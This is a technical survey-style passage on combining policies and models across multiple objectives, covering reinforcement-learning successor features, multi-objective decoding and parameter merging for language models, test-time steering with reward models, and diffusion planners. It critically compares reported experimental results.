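The theorem doesn't guarantee the best possible behaviour, because generalised policy improvement finds a compromise only if some existing policy would continue towards it after the first step. Suppose door Y instead opens onto a corridor, with (0.6, 0.6) at the far end and a passage back to door X halfway along. Both single-objective policies would take the passage, since each can earn a full point behind X. Their successor features for door Y therefore reflect a delayed trip to X, worth slightly less than 0.5 after discounting, not the 0.6 at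 the end of the corridor, so the agent goes straight through door X.

*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound on the loss this weakness can cause. The bound grows with the distance between the user's weights and the nearest weights for which the collection contains an optimal policy. It also includes one term for errors in the learned successor features and another for preferences that no weighted sum can express. If the collection has only the two single-objective policies and the user wants equal weights, the distance term is as large as the biggest possible loss for rewards of that size, so the bound guarantees nothing. In a small grid world, Di Ventura and colleagues also found that the error from having too few policies increased as they added features, because the same policies had to cover a larger space of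 weights.

Unlike the product rule, successor features also require developers to observe every objective's reward while the agent learns, even when they are training a policy for only one objective.

Hunt and colleagues extended generalised policy improvement to soft Q-functions and compared it with averaging and with their own correction. In an 8 × 8 grid, averaging worked well when the goals were compatible, such as moving left and moving up. When the goals were moving left and moving right, the averaging agent failed to commit to either direction, while generalised policy improvement did well. Both methods did badly in a version of the corridor problem, where one corner offered separate rewards for the two objectives and the opposite corner offered a smaller reward for both. The corrected agent behaved optimally in all three cases.

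Hunt and colleagues then gave four simulated bodies (a moving point, a jointed arm, a jumping ball and a walking "ant") the same kind of choice, with rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75) in different places. Averaging failed with all four, while the corrected agent learned to reach the shared reward with each. Generalised policy improvement mostly missed it with the point and the arm but largely succeeded with the ball and the ant. A weight-conditioned Q-function, trained on the same experience, did well except with the ant. The researchers designed these tasks to defeat the earlier methods, so the results can't be used to estimate how often such cases occur in ordinary use.

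The researchers also tried a simpler correction, learned only for equal weights. For other weights, b and 1 − b, they multiplied it by 4b(1 − b), so at weights of 0.8 and 0.2 the agent would apply 64% of the learned correction. This did almost as well as the full version except on the moving point, where it performed well only after the researchers prevented its Q-values from falling below those of generalised policy improvement.

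### Choosing which policies to train

If the single-objective policies leave gaps, developers can train a few more for intermediate weights. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, give a method for choosing those weights. The method aims to build a *convex coverage set*, which contains an optimal policy for every weighting. They prove that once this set is complete, generalised policy improvement is optimal for all weights.

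The method, *optimistic linear support*, starts with one policy per objective. It then computes how the value of the best available policy changes as the weights vary. With two objectives, the graph of this value is made of straight segments, and the weights at which it bends are called *corner weights*. The gap between this value and the optimal value is always largest at a corner weight, so the algorithm needs to consider only those.

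In the two-door example, the first two policies are worth w and 1 − w, where w is the weight on the first objective. Both are worth 0.5 at w = 0.5. These two policies don't rule out an outcome of (1, 1), so the algorithm estimates that training at this weight might gain up to 0.5. Training there produces the policy that goes through door Y, which is worth 0.6 at every weight.

The graph now bends at w = 0.4 and w = 0.6. The most optimistic estimate at both points is 0.68, a possible gain of 0.08. Developers who can accept a shortfall of 0.08 can stop here. Otherwise, two more training runs show that nothing better exists. The collection is then complete, with three distinct policies from five runs.

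A collection can be useful before it is complete. Alegre and colleagues tested the method on a standard problem in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. After three training runs, generalised policy improvement already reproduced every policy in the full coverage set. With a simulated robot arm and four targets, the method solved the problem after five runs, while competing ways of choosing weights had not matched it after 15.

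Another experiment tested changing preferences directly by drawing new weights every 10,000 steps. The agent built with optimistic linear support always earned at least as much reward as the alternatives, without further learning. An ordinary agent that had to relearn its Q-function after each change struggled to keep up.

As with the car's driving styles, a finite set of policies can cover every weighting exactly only if developers train them without a KL penalty. The number of training runs now depends on how many distinct compromises the task allows, not just on the number of objectives.

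### Reusing a fixed library of policies

Sometimes developers can't train new policies and must work with the ones they have. *LEVER* (Vitenko, Ibrahim and Amer-Yahia, 2026) studies this case with a system that takes requests in ordinary language. A language model splits each request into subtasks, such as reaching the exit quickly and collecting gold. The system then finds stored policies for each subtask, ranks them by predicted reward, and adds up the Q-functions of the selected policies. It does all this without interacting with the environment.

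The main tests used grids of 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 squares, with five random layouts for each configuration. The four objectives, weighted equally, were reaching the exit, collecting gold, avoiding hazards and pulling a lever. The researchers compared the combined policies with policies trained from scratch for 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 episodes on the summed rewards.

With γ = 0, the combined policies earned close to what the newly trained ones did, and sometimes more, while taking far less time to produce. But an agent with γ = 0 considers only its next reward, and the sum of two immediate rewards is exactly the immediate reward for the combined task, so the two-door problem can't arise. The comparison policies also optimized only the next reward, and all the agents had frequent small rewards to guide them. The result therefore supports the system's way of finding and selecting policies, but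 doesn't test whether combining them can handle later conflicts.

When Vitenko and colleagues used policies trained to look ahead (γ = 0.99), performance became less reliable. The system still added Q-values without accounting for how the combined agent's later choices would differ from those of the original policies. With neural network policies, it used a form of generalised policy improvement that compares the Q-values each policy learned for its own objective, without recalculating them for the new weights. Barreto and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this shortcut. In the two-door example, the shortcut would choose door X, because its Q-value under one of the policies is a full point.

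Gaps in the stored data also limit the combined policy, and changing the combination rule cannot fill them. The system combines Q-values only for situations and actions that every selected policy has recorded. If the gold-collecting policy never visited the squares near the exit, the combined policy has no values there, even if the exit-seeking policy visited them often.

Searching more of the library can help, but the time it takes grows quickly. Using only the top-ranked policy for each subtask was fastest, but one ranking error could spoil the result. With several objectives, trying every combination often took longer than training a new policy. Vitenko and colleagues used the top three policies per subtask, which means up to 81 combinations for a request with four subtasks. This captured most of the achievable reward, and on the larger grid with neural network policies it was orders of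 magnitude faster than training from scratch.

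## Combining language models while they write

Language models write one token at a time, which makes the product rule easy to apply. At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. In *multi-objective decoding* (MOD), Shi and colleagues multiply each model's logits by the weight of its objective, add up the results for each token across the models, and choose the token with the highest total.

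### Mixing the models' predictions

Suppose a user asks about a medicine, and the answer could begin with "Take" or "Ask". A model trained for helpfulness gives these words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2. A model trained for harmlessness gives them 0.1 and 0.6. With equal weights, the product rule gives scores of 0.26 for "Take" and 0.35 for "Ask", so the answer begins with "Ask". If the user raises the weight on helpfulness to 0.8, the scores become 0.47 and 0.25, and the answer begins with "Take". MOD doesn't rescale the scores to sum to one, because that would not change which is larger. Both models then take the chosen word as input and predict the next one. The user can change the weights between any two words.

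Shi and colleagues prove that, under the product rule, the most likely complete response is the one the reference model is most likely to write among all responses above a certain weighted reward. Always taking the top token is a shortcut that can miss this response. In the two-door example, MOD would choose door X every time.

MOD requires all the models to share a vocabulary because it adds their scores for the same token. The models can otherwise differ, even in size. But every model must process every token, so five objectives take five forward passes per token. Shi and colleagues reduce memory use with *low-rank adapters*, small sets of extra parameters that modify one shared model.

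Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, estimate that mixing a trained model with its reference model roughly doubles decoding time and memory. They instead fit both into one model by copying the bottom layer and training only the copy. The text goes through both versions of that layer, and the two resulting streams pass separately through the same remaining layers before the system blends their logits. This avoids storing a second full model, but processing two streams still makes generation slower than with an ordinary model.

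Zhu and colleagues used this design to let a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model move between long and short reasoning. The amount of reasoning changed mostly around the halfway setting rather than evenly across the range. Blending the streams in the early layers instead of at the logits often made the model repeat exclamation marks.

### How well MOD worked

Shi and colleagues tested MOD in 2024 on models that are now far out of date, so their results are mainly of historical interest. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a LLaMA 2 model with 7 billion parameters on conversations with an assistant, then used PPO to train three versions of it, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. They compared MOD with averaging the three models' parameters and with training a new model on each weighting of the rewards.

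MOD beat parameter averaging on all three pairs of objectives. With equal weights on all three objectives, its overall reward was 12.8% higher. But it did worse than the models trained for each exact weighting when the trade-off was between harmlessness and humour.

In a second experiment, on summaries of Reddit posts, MOD also generally beat the directly trained models. Those models optimise the weighted reward that MOD only approximates, so they had probably not reached their optimum.

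The 12.8% figure is hard to interpret. Adding a constant to every reward would change the percentage without changing which responses anyone prefers. The scores also came from reward models, and Shi and colleagues warn that a higher reward alone doesn't prove that a method is better, since a model can learn to exploit flaws in the reward.

Their most ambitious test combined three models. CodeTülu, with 7 billion parameters, was trained to write code by imitating examples. The other two had 13 billion parameters each and were tuned with DPO, one for safety and the other for general response quality. The weights below are in that order.

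| Model or weights | Coding | Mathematics | Reasoning | Toxicity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 41.7 | 33 | 49.1 | 5 |
| Safety model | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0 |
| Quality model | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 22.0 | 48.5 | 55.7 | 0.01 |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 35.4 | 49 | 55 | 0.63 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 45.1 | 44 | 53.0 | 0.58 |

The last combination beat the coding model by between 7.9% and 33.3% on reasoning, mathematics and coding, and almost eliminated its toxicity. But the 33.3% gain was in mathematics, where the coding model was weak and the combination still scored below the other two models. With equal weights, the combination scored lower on coding than any of the three models alone.

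These models did not meet the conditions for the exact product rule, so intermediate weights were not guaranteed to produce intermediate ability. The experiment shows that mixing such models can work well, but developers would have to test each setting.

### Averaging the parameters

The method that MOD outperformed comes from *Rewarded soups* (2023). It averages the models themselves:

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …

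Here θ₁ is the full list of the first model's parameters, θ₂ is the second's, and so on. The result is one ordinary model, so each token takes one forward pass, regardless of the number of objectives.

To be merged by averaging their parameters, models must have the same architecture, so that each parameter has a counterpart in the others. They also need the same starting point, because two networks can behave identically with very different parameters. Shi and colleagues give an example from the attention layers of a language model, which multiply two parameter matrices. Reversing the signs of both matrices leaves the product unchanged, so the model behaves as before. But averaging the original matrices equally with the reversed ones gives zero, so the merged layer no longer works.

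If training changes only the final linear layer, averaging the parameters gives exactly the same logits as MOD. Changes in earlier layers pass through nonlinear steps, so the two methods then give different logits.

Shahriar, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Time LLM Alignment in Single and Multidomain Preference Spectrum*, used similar arithmetic to adjust a single quality. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give expert medical answers, subtracted its old parameters from its new ones, and added the difference back at various strengths. When they added half the difference, GPT-4 classed all the sampled answers as expert, compared with 90% for the original model. When they subtracted 0.7 times the difference, GPT-4 classed none as expert, 60% as general and 40% as avoiding the question. Combining the differences for several fields was harder, because the difference for one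 field could also affect the level of expertise in the others.

### Why the best model may lie elsewhere

Averaging can only produce models that lie between the trained ones. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show with a small example why the best compromise may lie elsewhere. They imagine a model with two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

R₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

R₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

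The first reward is highest at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1). With equal weights, averaging the models at these two points gives (2, 0), but the best model is at (2, −0.6). The second reward falls four times as fast as the first when y moves away from its best value, so the best compromise has a y value closer to the second model's. Averaging uses only the positions of the two optima, not how steeply each reward falls around them.

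Changing the proportions of the average doesn't solve the problem, because (2, −0.6) is not on the line between the two models. Xie and colleagues train both models on mixed rewards, one with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and the other with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The average of these two models is almost exactly at the best point.

| Model | x | y | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average of the single-objective models | 2 | 0 | −3.50 |
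| Best point on the line between them | 2.43 | −0.43 | −2.86 |
| Equal average of the mixed-reward models | 2 | −0.58 | −2.60 |
| Best possible | 2 | −0.60 | −2.60 |

The simple average would be exactly right if both rewards fell at the same rate in every direction, but this isn't guaranteed for real language models. Shi and colleagues prove that averaging can't always produce the best compromise, even with a KL penalty.

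*Bone Soups* turns the example into a training method. It trains each model with most of the weight on one objective and the rest split equally among the others. To choose the main weight, Xie and colleagues train with 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for a fifth of the usual steps and keep the value with the best hypervolume.

The proportions for merging now differ from the user's weights. With two objectives and a main weight of 0.7, the first model already suits a user who wants a 70/30 balance, and a user who wants 50/50 gets an equal average of the two models. A user who wants 90/10 gets 1.5 times the first model's parameters minus 0.5 times the second's. Strong preferences therefore require extrapolating beyond the trained models, where there is less reason to trust the arithmetic.

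Xie and colleagues compared the methods on the same kind of assistant and summary tasks that Shi and colleagues used. The numbers are hypervolumes.

| Trade-off | Rewarded Soups | MOD | Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| Helpfulness and humour | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| Two measures of summary quality | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.12 |

Bone Soups had the largest hypervolume each time. Mixed training may not explain the whole gain, because the method also moves the merged model further from its starting point, by an amount chosen on validation data. MOD and simple averaging scored almost the same, whereas Shi and colleagues found a clear lead for MOD on the assistant task.

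The improvement in Bone Soups makes its models less independent. Each model trains on every reward, so developers must know all the objectives before training starts.

### Steering a frozen model

The methods so far require developers to train the language model itself, once per objective. If the model is very large, developers may prefer to leave it unchanged and train something smaller to guide it.

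An ordinary reward model is poorly suited to this job because it scores finished responses. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reward model's scores for unfinished text are often inaccurate, and that completing the response for every possible next token takes a lot of computation.

One solution is a *value model*, which predicts from an unfinished response how much reward the finished one will earn. If every value model predicts the reward when the frozen model writes the rest, developers can safely add the predictions together because, as with successor features, they all describe the same future. However, the predictions leave out any benefit from also steering the later choices.

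Another solution is an *autoregressive reward model*, a language model that serves as a scorer. Developers train it on pairs of responses to give the preferred response a higher total log-probability than the rejected one. That total is a sum over tokens, so every token gets its own score. During writing, the next token's probability is

p(token) ∝ p_frozen(token) · p_reward(token)^(1/β).

GenARM, an earlier method, trains one such reward model per objective and multiplies their probabilities together, with each objective's weight in the exponent of its model's probability. Lin and colleagues point out that every reward model has to run for every token, and that the models' combined guidance may not match the balance the user asked for because each was trained separately.

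PARM replaces them with one reward model that takes the weights as input. It uses a form of low-rank adapter. An ordinary adapter changes a large parameter matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices, B and A. PARM inserts a small square matrix W between them:

θ(w) = θ₀ + s · B · W(w) · A,

where θ₀ is the original matrix and s is a fixed scale. Part of W stays the same for all users and captures what the objectives have in common. The other part, only four rows by four columns in the experiments, depends on the user's weights.

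At each training step, Lin and colleagues draw random weights for the objectives, calculate a loss for each one, and update the model on the weighted sum. PARM is a small model conditioned on these weights and attached to a large frozen one. Because it trains directly on compromises between objectives, it can in principle learn that a promising opening leads to conflict later, which a combination of independently trained reward models cannot learn.

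### Conflicting results for PARM

Lin and colleagues tested PARM on prompts that ask for harmful help, using 11 weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness. Alpaca-7B was both the frozen model and the basis for the reward models. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) later compared three of the same methods with the same dataset and frozen model. "Average reward" in the table is the weighted reward averaged over the weightings tested.

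| Method | Hypervolume, Lin and colleagues | Average reward, Lin and colleagues | Hypervolume, Chen and colleagues | Average reward, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 69.8 | 1.40 | – | – |
| MOD | 90.0 | 2.15 | 114.1 | 0.513 |
| GenARM | 99.3 | 0.80 | 110.7 | 0.506 |
| PARM | 113.4 | 2.59 | 102.6 | 0.502 |

The two comparisons rank the methods by hypervolume in opposite orders. Training settings may explain part of the difference. Lin and colleagues trained the MOD models with β = 0.01, while Chen and colleagues used the original value of 0.1. Very weak penalties can make a product of models unreliable, so the lower value may have put MOD at a disadvantage. Lin and colleagues also trained PARM for two passes through the data and GenARM for one.

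GenARM's results also show why hypervolume should be used with a second measure. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, GenARM had the second-largest hypervolume but the lowest average reward. It could produce good trade-offs, but they often didn't match the users' weights.

There is stronger evidence that a small model can steer a large one. When Lin and colleagues used their 7-billion-parameter reward model to guide a frozen 65-billion-parameter model, PARM again scored best, with an average reward of 3.46 against 1.81 for GenARM. Chen and colleagues found that GenARM outperformed PARM at this size too, but both methods scored higher with the large frozen model than with the small one.

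With three objectives and a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model, PARM took 39 seconds to generate 512 tokens, and GenARM took 48. Lin and colleagues describe PARM as faster by a factor equal to the number of objectives, but that applies only to the reward models. The larger frozen model still has to run for every token, and PARM's total time was about 20% shorter.

### Using prompts in place of trained models

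Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, build the signal for each objective without any training. They give the same language model the user's question several times, each time with a different instruction, such as "use concise language". The signal for a token is

β · log( p(token with the instruction) / p(token without it) ).

This is the earlier formula for recovering a reward from a trained model, with the instructed model replacing the trained one. It can cover any objective that a user can describe. But if an instruction has little effect on the model, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the signal almost disappears. Luo and colleagues found that higher signals correlated with higher scores from a language model judge. This supports the substitution but doesn't show that it works for every objective.

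MATO also adjusts the weights as the response grows. It adds up each objective's signal over the text so far, calls the total Sₖ, and sets the new weight to

wₖ* ∝ wₖ · exp(−Sₖ / τ),

then rescales the weights to sum to one. An objective with a low total gains weight. Suppose a user gives equal weights to expertise and accessibility, and their totals so far are 2 and 1. With τ = 1, the weights for the next token become 0.27 and 0.73. With τ = 5, they barely move, to 0.45 and 0.55.

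This rule changes what the user's weights mean. If someone chooses 0.8 and 0.2 with τ = 1, the first objective gets a head start of 1.4 points of accumulated signal. Once it leads by that amount, both weights are 0.5. The head start is the same for any response length, so the user's choice may influence a long answer less than a short one.

MATO preserves that choice in another way, by multiplying the combined predictions by those from one further prompt, which lists all the objectives and their original weights. The exponents then sum to two, and MATO doesn't divide by the uninstructed model's probabilities to compensate. The uninstructed model's default tendencies therefore count twice, which favours tokens that were already likely.

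A final step makes 80 small updates to the probabilities. The updates exaggerate the difference between the instructed and uninstructed predictions while limiting how far the result moves from the combined prediction. They use only arithmetic on existing probabilities, so they need no further forward passes.

Luo and colleagues removed parts of the method to measure their effects, using a model with 0.6 billion parameters and four preferences per question. The first column gives the share of responses that scored at least 3 out of 5 on all four preferences.

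| Version | All four satisfied | Average lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 27% | 1.87 |
| Fixed weights | 26% | 1.80 |
| No final updates | 24% | 1.83 |
| Neither | 21% | 1.62 |

Adjusting the weights helped more without the final updates, which suggests that the two steps have some of the same effect. All four preferences began with equal weights, so the experiment doesn't test whether the rule preserves a choice to weight some preferences more than others.

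For M objectives, MATO needs M + 2 forward passes per token: one for each objective, one for the combined prompt and one without instructions. It took 0.16 seconds per token, compared with 0.05 for a single trained model. Running the prompts in parallel reduced this to 0.12–0.15 seconds.

### Letting the objectives bid

Chen and colleagues argue that adding objectives together can hide conflicts between them. Their method, CAGE, treats the objectives as bidders competing to influence a frozen model. The idea comes from economic models of *common agency*, in which several parties offer incentives to one decision-maker.

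At each step, separate reward models value the 50 likeliest next tokens for each objective. An objective's bid on a token can be anything from zero up to that value multiplied by the user's weight. The frozen model's probabilities then change according to the total bids:

p(token) ∝ p_frozen(token) · exp(total bid / τ).

Each objective's payoff is the weighted value of the token chosen, minus its bid on that token. A higher bid makes a favoured token more likely but reduces the payoff if that token is chosen. The algorithm finds the best bid for each objective while holding the other objectives' bids fixed, and repeats this until the bids stop changing.

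Bidding can give worse results than adding even when the objectives agree. Suppose the frozen model considers two tokens equally likely, two objectives each assign a weighted value of 0.15 to the first token and zero to the second, and τ is 0.1. Adding gives the first token a probability of 95%. Under CAGE it stays at 50%, because neither objective gains by bidding. If one objective bid 0.01, the probability would rise to 52.5%, and the other objective would benefit without bidding. But the bidder's net value from the first token would fall from 0.15 to 0.14, which would lower its expected net value from 0.075 to 0.0735.

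The theory also weakens the case against adding the objectives together. Chen and colleagues describe the final result as maximising the ordinary weighted sum, minus a KL penalty and a second penalty for making any candidate token much less likely than before. On this account, CAGE still combines the objectives into one total, and the bidding mainly limits how strongly that total changes the model's token probabilities.

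CAGE had a hypervolume of 261 on the safety task with Alpaca-7B, more than twice that of any competitor. However, the comparison did not hold steering strength constant. GenARM used each weighted signal at its normal strength, while CAGE divided the bids by τ = 0.1, so a full bid had ten times the effect. GenARM might also have done better with stronger steering. CAGE remained competitive when Chen and colleagues raised τ as high as 0.4, but even then a full bid had 2.5 times the normal strength. A fair test of bidding would compare it with plain adding at several matched strengths.

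CAGE's advantage almost disappeared on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour together. Over 31 weightings, it had a hypervolume of 7.26 against 7.17 for GenARM, and an average reward of 0.723 against 0.684. It did worse than GenARM when users gave no weight to helpfulness. CAGE was also slower because of the bidding, taking 67 seconds per prompt on the safety task, compared with 22 for GenARM and 14 for PARM.

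### What each method needs

All these methods need access to a model's parameters or its next-token probabilities, so none works with a service that returns only finished text. Methods that change a model's parameters or prompt have to process the existing text again if the user changes the objectives' weights partway through a response. In the table, M is the number of objectives.

| Method | Models stored | Passes per token | Access needed | To change the weights |
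|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | M, or one with M adapters | M | Token probabilities; shared vocabulary | Use new numbers at the next token |
| Rewarded Soups | M | 1 | Parameters; same architecture and starting point | Average all the parameters again |
| Bone Soups | M | 1 | As above, plus every reward during training | Calculate new proportions and average again |
| GenARM | 1 frozen, M reward models | 1 frozen, M reward | Token probabilities; shared vocabulary | Use new numbers at the next token |
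| PARM | 1 frozen, 1 reward model | 1 frozen, 1 reward | Token probabilities; shared vocabulary | Recalculate the reward model's small matrices |
| MATO | 1 | M + 2 | Token probabilities under several prompts | Use new numbers and rewrite the combined prompt |
| CAGE | 1 frozen, M reward models | 1 frozen, M reward, plus bidding | Token probabilities; shared vocabulary | Use new limits on the bids at the next token |

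## Combining planners for agents that act in the world

A *diffusion planner* produces a whole plan at once. It starts with a sequence of random numbers that represent the agent's future states, and removes noise from the entire sequence in many small steps. This seems to avoid the two-door problem, because the agent doesn't have to choose a door before planning the rest of the route. Li and colleagues combine such planners in TORA ("Train Once, Realign Anytime").

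### How TORA makes a plan

TORA learns only from recordings of past behaviour. Developers first train one diffusion planner, the reference model, on all the recordings. It learns which sequences of states are typical, such as how a walking robot's joints move from one moment to the next.

They then make one copy of this planner for each objective and fine-tune it with DPO. Each training pair consists of two short stretches from different recordings, labeled by which one earned more reward on the objective. For speed, that is the faster stretch. Nobody has to judge the pairs by eye or attach weights to the recordings. However, DPO discards the scale of the reward, so the user's weights have a less precise meaning than in the theory.

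At inference, all the planners examine the same noisy draft, and each predicts the noise in it. The system adds up the predictions using the current weights and removes a little of the result:

plan ← plan − η · (w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + …)

Here ε₁ is the first planner's prediction and η is the step size. A noise prediction is a score with its sign reversed and its scale changed, so this step follows the weighted sum of the scores. The sum comes from the product rule because taking logarithms turns the weighted product of probabilities into a weighted sum, and taking the gradient removes the rescaling constant, which is the same for every plan.

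The finished plan contains states but no actions. A separate network, the *inverse dynamics model*, takes the current state and a planned state a few moments later and outputs an action that should lead from one to the other. Developers train it once on the same recordings, and it works for any weights.

### Results on simulated robots

Li and colleagues tested TORA on four simulated robots with two objectives each. Three balanced speed against energy saving, and the fourth, a four-legged "ant", balanced movement in two directions. The recordings came from expert policies. For each robot, the researchers tried 501 weightings and calculated the hypervolume of the results. The table compares TORA with the best of four other methods that also trained without weights. The units are millions, except for the swimmer, where they are tens of thousands.

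| Robot | TORA | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6.21 ± 0.02 | 5.52 ± 0.02 |
| HalfCheetah | 5.71 ± 0.19 | 5.59 ± 0.03 |
| Swimmer | 3.17 ± 0.00 | 3.19 ± 0.01 |
| Walker2d | 5.16 ± 0.00 | 5.10 ± 0.02 |

TORA came first on three of the four robots, but only its lead on the ant is large. The difference on HalfCheetah is smaller than the spread in TORA's own results.

A harder comparison is with *MODULI* (2024), a weight-conditioned diffusion planner. The two methods reached similar trade-offs on three robots, but TORA did slightly worse on the ant. Li and colleagues suggest that *MODULI* benefited because the test weights were close to or the same as those in its training data. If so, training without such weights hurt TORA's results only slightly.

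As GenARM's results showed, a method can have a large hypervolume without giving users the trade-offs they asked for.

The second experiment used six tasks in which a simulated ball, car or drone had to move quickly without leaving a safe region or hitting obstacles. Li and colleagues treated reward and safety cost as two objectives and scaled the cost so that any value below one was acceptable. The table compares TORA with OASIS, which uses a diffusion model to generate safe trajectories and then trains an ordinary agent on them.

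| Task | TORA reward | TORA cost | OASIS reward | OASIS cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| CarRun | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| DroneRun | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| BallCircle | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| CarCircle | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| DroneCircle | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

The average costs of TORA and OASIS stayed below the limit on every task. Among the safe methods, TORA had the highest reward on BallRun and DroneRun and tied for the highest on BallCircle. It did much worse than OASIS on the last two tasks. On BallRun, its cost varied by 0.22 around the average of 0.92, so some runs may have exceeded the limit.

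These results also depend on how Li and colleagues chose the weights. For each task, they tried many weightings of reward and safety, discarded those that broke the limit, and kept the one with the highest reward. The experiment therefore shows that a safe setting existed and could be found without retraining, but not that a user who picked a weight in advance would have stayed within the limit.

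### Why adding scores is only approximate

TORA's theorem concerns finished plans, but the algorithm adds scores while the plans are still noisy. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) explains why the two cases differ. Sampling correctly from a product of models requires, at each denoising step, the score of the distribution obtained by multiplying the models' distributions and then adding noise. Adding the models' scores instead gives the score of a different distribution, in which noise was added to each model's distribution before they were multiplied.

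Suppose a plan consists of a single number, the car's speed. The energy-saving planner's speeds follow a bell curve centred at 50 km/h with a standard deviation of 1, and the fast planner's follow one centred at 60 km/h with a standard deviation of 3. With equal weights, the exact product of the two curves is centred at 51 km/h, because the energy-saving planner's curve is much narrower and falls faster on either side of its peak.

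If we now add noise with a standard deviation of 4 to the product, its centre stays at 51. If we instead add the noise to each planner's distribution before multiplying, the product's centre moves to 54. The noise makes the two distributions almost equally wide, with standard deviations of 4.1 and 5, which hides most of the difference between a narrow preference and a broad one.

The sum of the scores becomes correct as the noise disappears, but by then the earlier steps have already pulled the draft towards higher speeds. Using more steps can't fix this, because even with infinitely small steps the usual random denoising process would end at 52.5 km/h on average. If the two bell curves had been equally wide, the sum would have been exact at every noise level, so some models combine without error.

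This is the two-door problem in another form. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and Zou, 2026) describes denoising as a series of decisions, where each action produces a slightly cleaner draft and the reward arrives only at the end. A diffusion planner chooses all the states together, but it does so over a series of denoising steps, and the models being combined may disagree at later steps.

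### How much the approximation costs

The best evidence on the size of the error comes from image generation. In *Diffusion Blend*, Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of the image model Stable Diffusion for each reward. They then added the copies' denoising directions together using the user's weights, much as TORA does.

They also worked out what this leaves out. For a noisy image x, the exact adjustment to the reference model's score is the gradient of

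log E[ exp(R / β) ],

where R is the reward of the finished image and E averages over the images that the reference model might produce from x. Diffusion Blend replaces this with the gradient of E[R / β]. The replacement is useful because averages can be added. The average of a weighted reward is the weighted sum of the separate averages, whereas logarithms of averaged exponentials don't combine this way.

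The two expressions are equal when the noisy image already determines the reward, but differ when it could still become either a very good or a very bad image. Cheng and colleagues prove a bound on the difference and explain that the error should shrink towards the end of denoising and grow when β is very small. For a planner, this suggests that the risk is greatest early, when a draft plan could still become either of two quite different routes.

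Cheng and colleagues then compared the blend with models retrained for each weighting. One reward measured how well an image matched its prompt, and the other measured its appearance. The table gives the weighted reward, calculated from the average scores on their 1,000 test prompts.

| Weight on matching the prompt | Original model | Parameter averaging | Blend | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
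| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | −0.18 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | −0.20 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

The blend achieved between 93% and 100% of the improvement that came from retraining, so leaving out the correction made little difference in this experiment. But β was 0.1 throughout, and a weaker penalty might have produced a larger error. The error may also matter less for images than for plans, because an image slightly between two styles can still look good, while a path halfway between two routes around a tree runs into the tree.

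Running two models took 11.1 seconds per image, compared with 5.5 for one. Cheng and colleagues avoid most of the extra time by using only one fine-tuned model at each denoising step, picked at random with a probability equal to its weight. They prove that this gives the same distribution as the blend when the steps are infinitely small. In practice it took 5.6 seconds per image, and the weighted rewards stayed within about 0.02 of the blend's. The method doesn't work with negative weights, since a probability can't be negative.

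Zhang and colleagues criticise Diffusion Blend for dropping terms whose effect is hard to measure, and present a combination rule that they prove is exact. If the models use different amounts of randomness at a step, the rule gives more influence to the model with less. If the amounts are equal, the rule reduces to the weighted sum that Diffusion Blend uses.

The same arithmetic can be exact in one paper and approximate in another because the papers define the best model differently. Zhang and colleagues judge each denoising step by the reward that would follow if the original, unaligned model completed the remaining steps. As with the value models for language, the predictions add up exactly because they all use the same model for the remaining steps, but they ignore any steering of those steps. The finished images may therefore not be the best ones for the weighted reward.

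### Correcting the sampling

One correction, used by Du and colleagues, is to take several extra steps at each noise level. Each step moves the draft along the combined score and adds fresh noise, so that the draft settles into the combined distribution before the noise level falls. This is a form of *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), a family of methods that draws samples by making many small random moves. The combined distribution at each level still isn't the noised version of the final product, but this no longer matters because the levels only have to lead gradually to the right distribution at the end.

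In one test, the researchers took a model that had learned to place a single object at a given position and combined several of its predictions to place up to five. Ordinary denoising put all five objects in the right places 57% of the time, and the best MCMC method for this model raised that to 62%. With a redesigned model that outputs an *energy*, a number used to calculate the relative probability of two images, MCMC raised the figure from 51% to 73%.

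The redesign helps because it lets the sampler check each proposed move and reject some of the bad ones. It also doubles the memory and computation needed, and the more advanced samplers can take five times as long as ordinary denoising. *MCMC-Correction of Score-Based Diffusion Models for Model Composition* (Sjöberg, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2026) shows how to keep the check without the redesign. The method estimates the relative probability of two drafts by adding up an ordinary model's scores along a path between them. Its relative improvements were similar in size to those from energy models.

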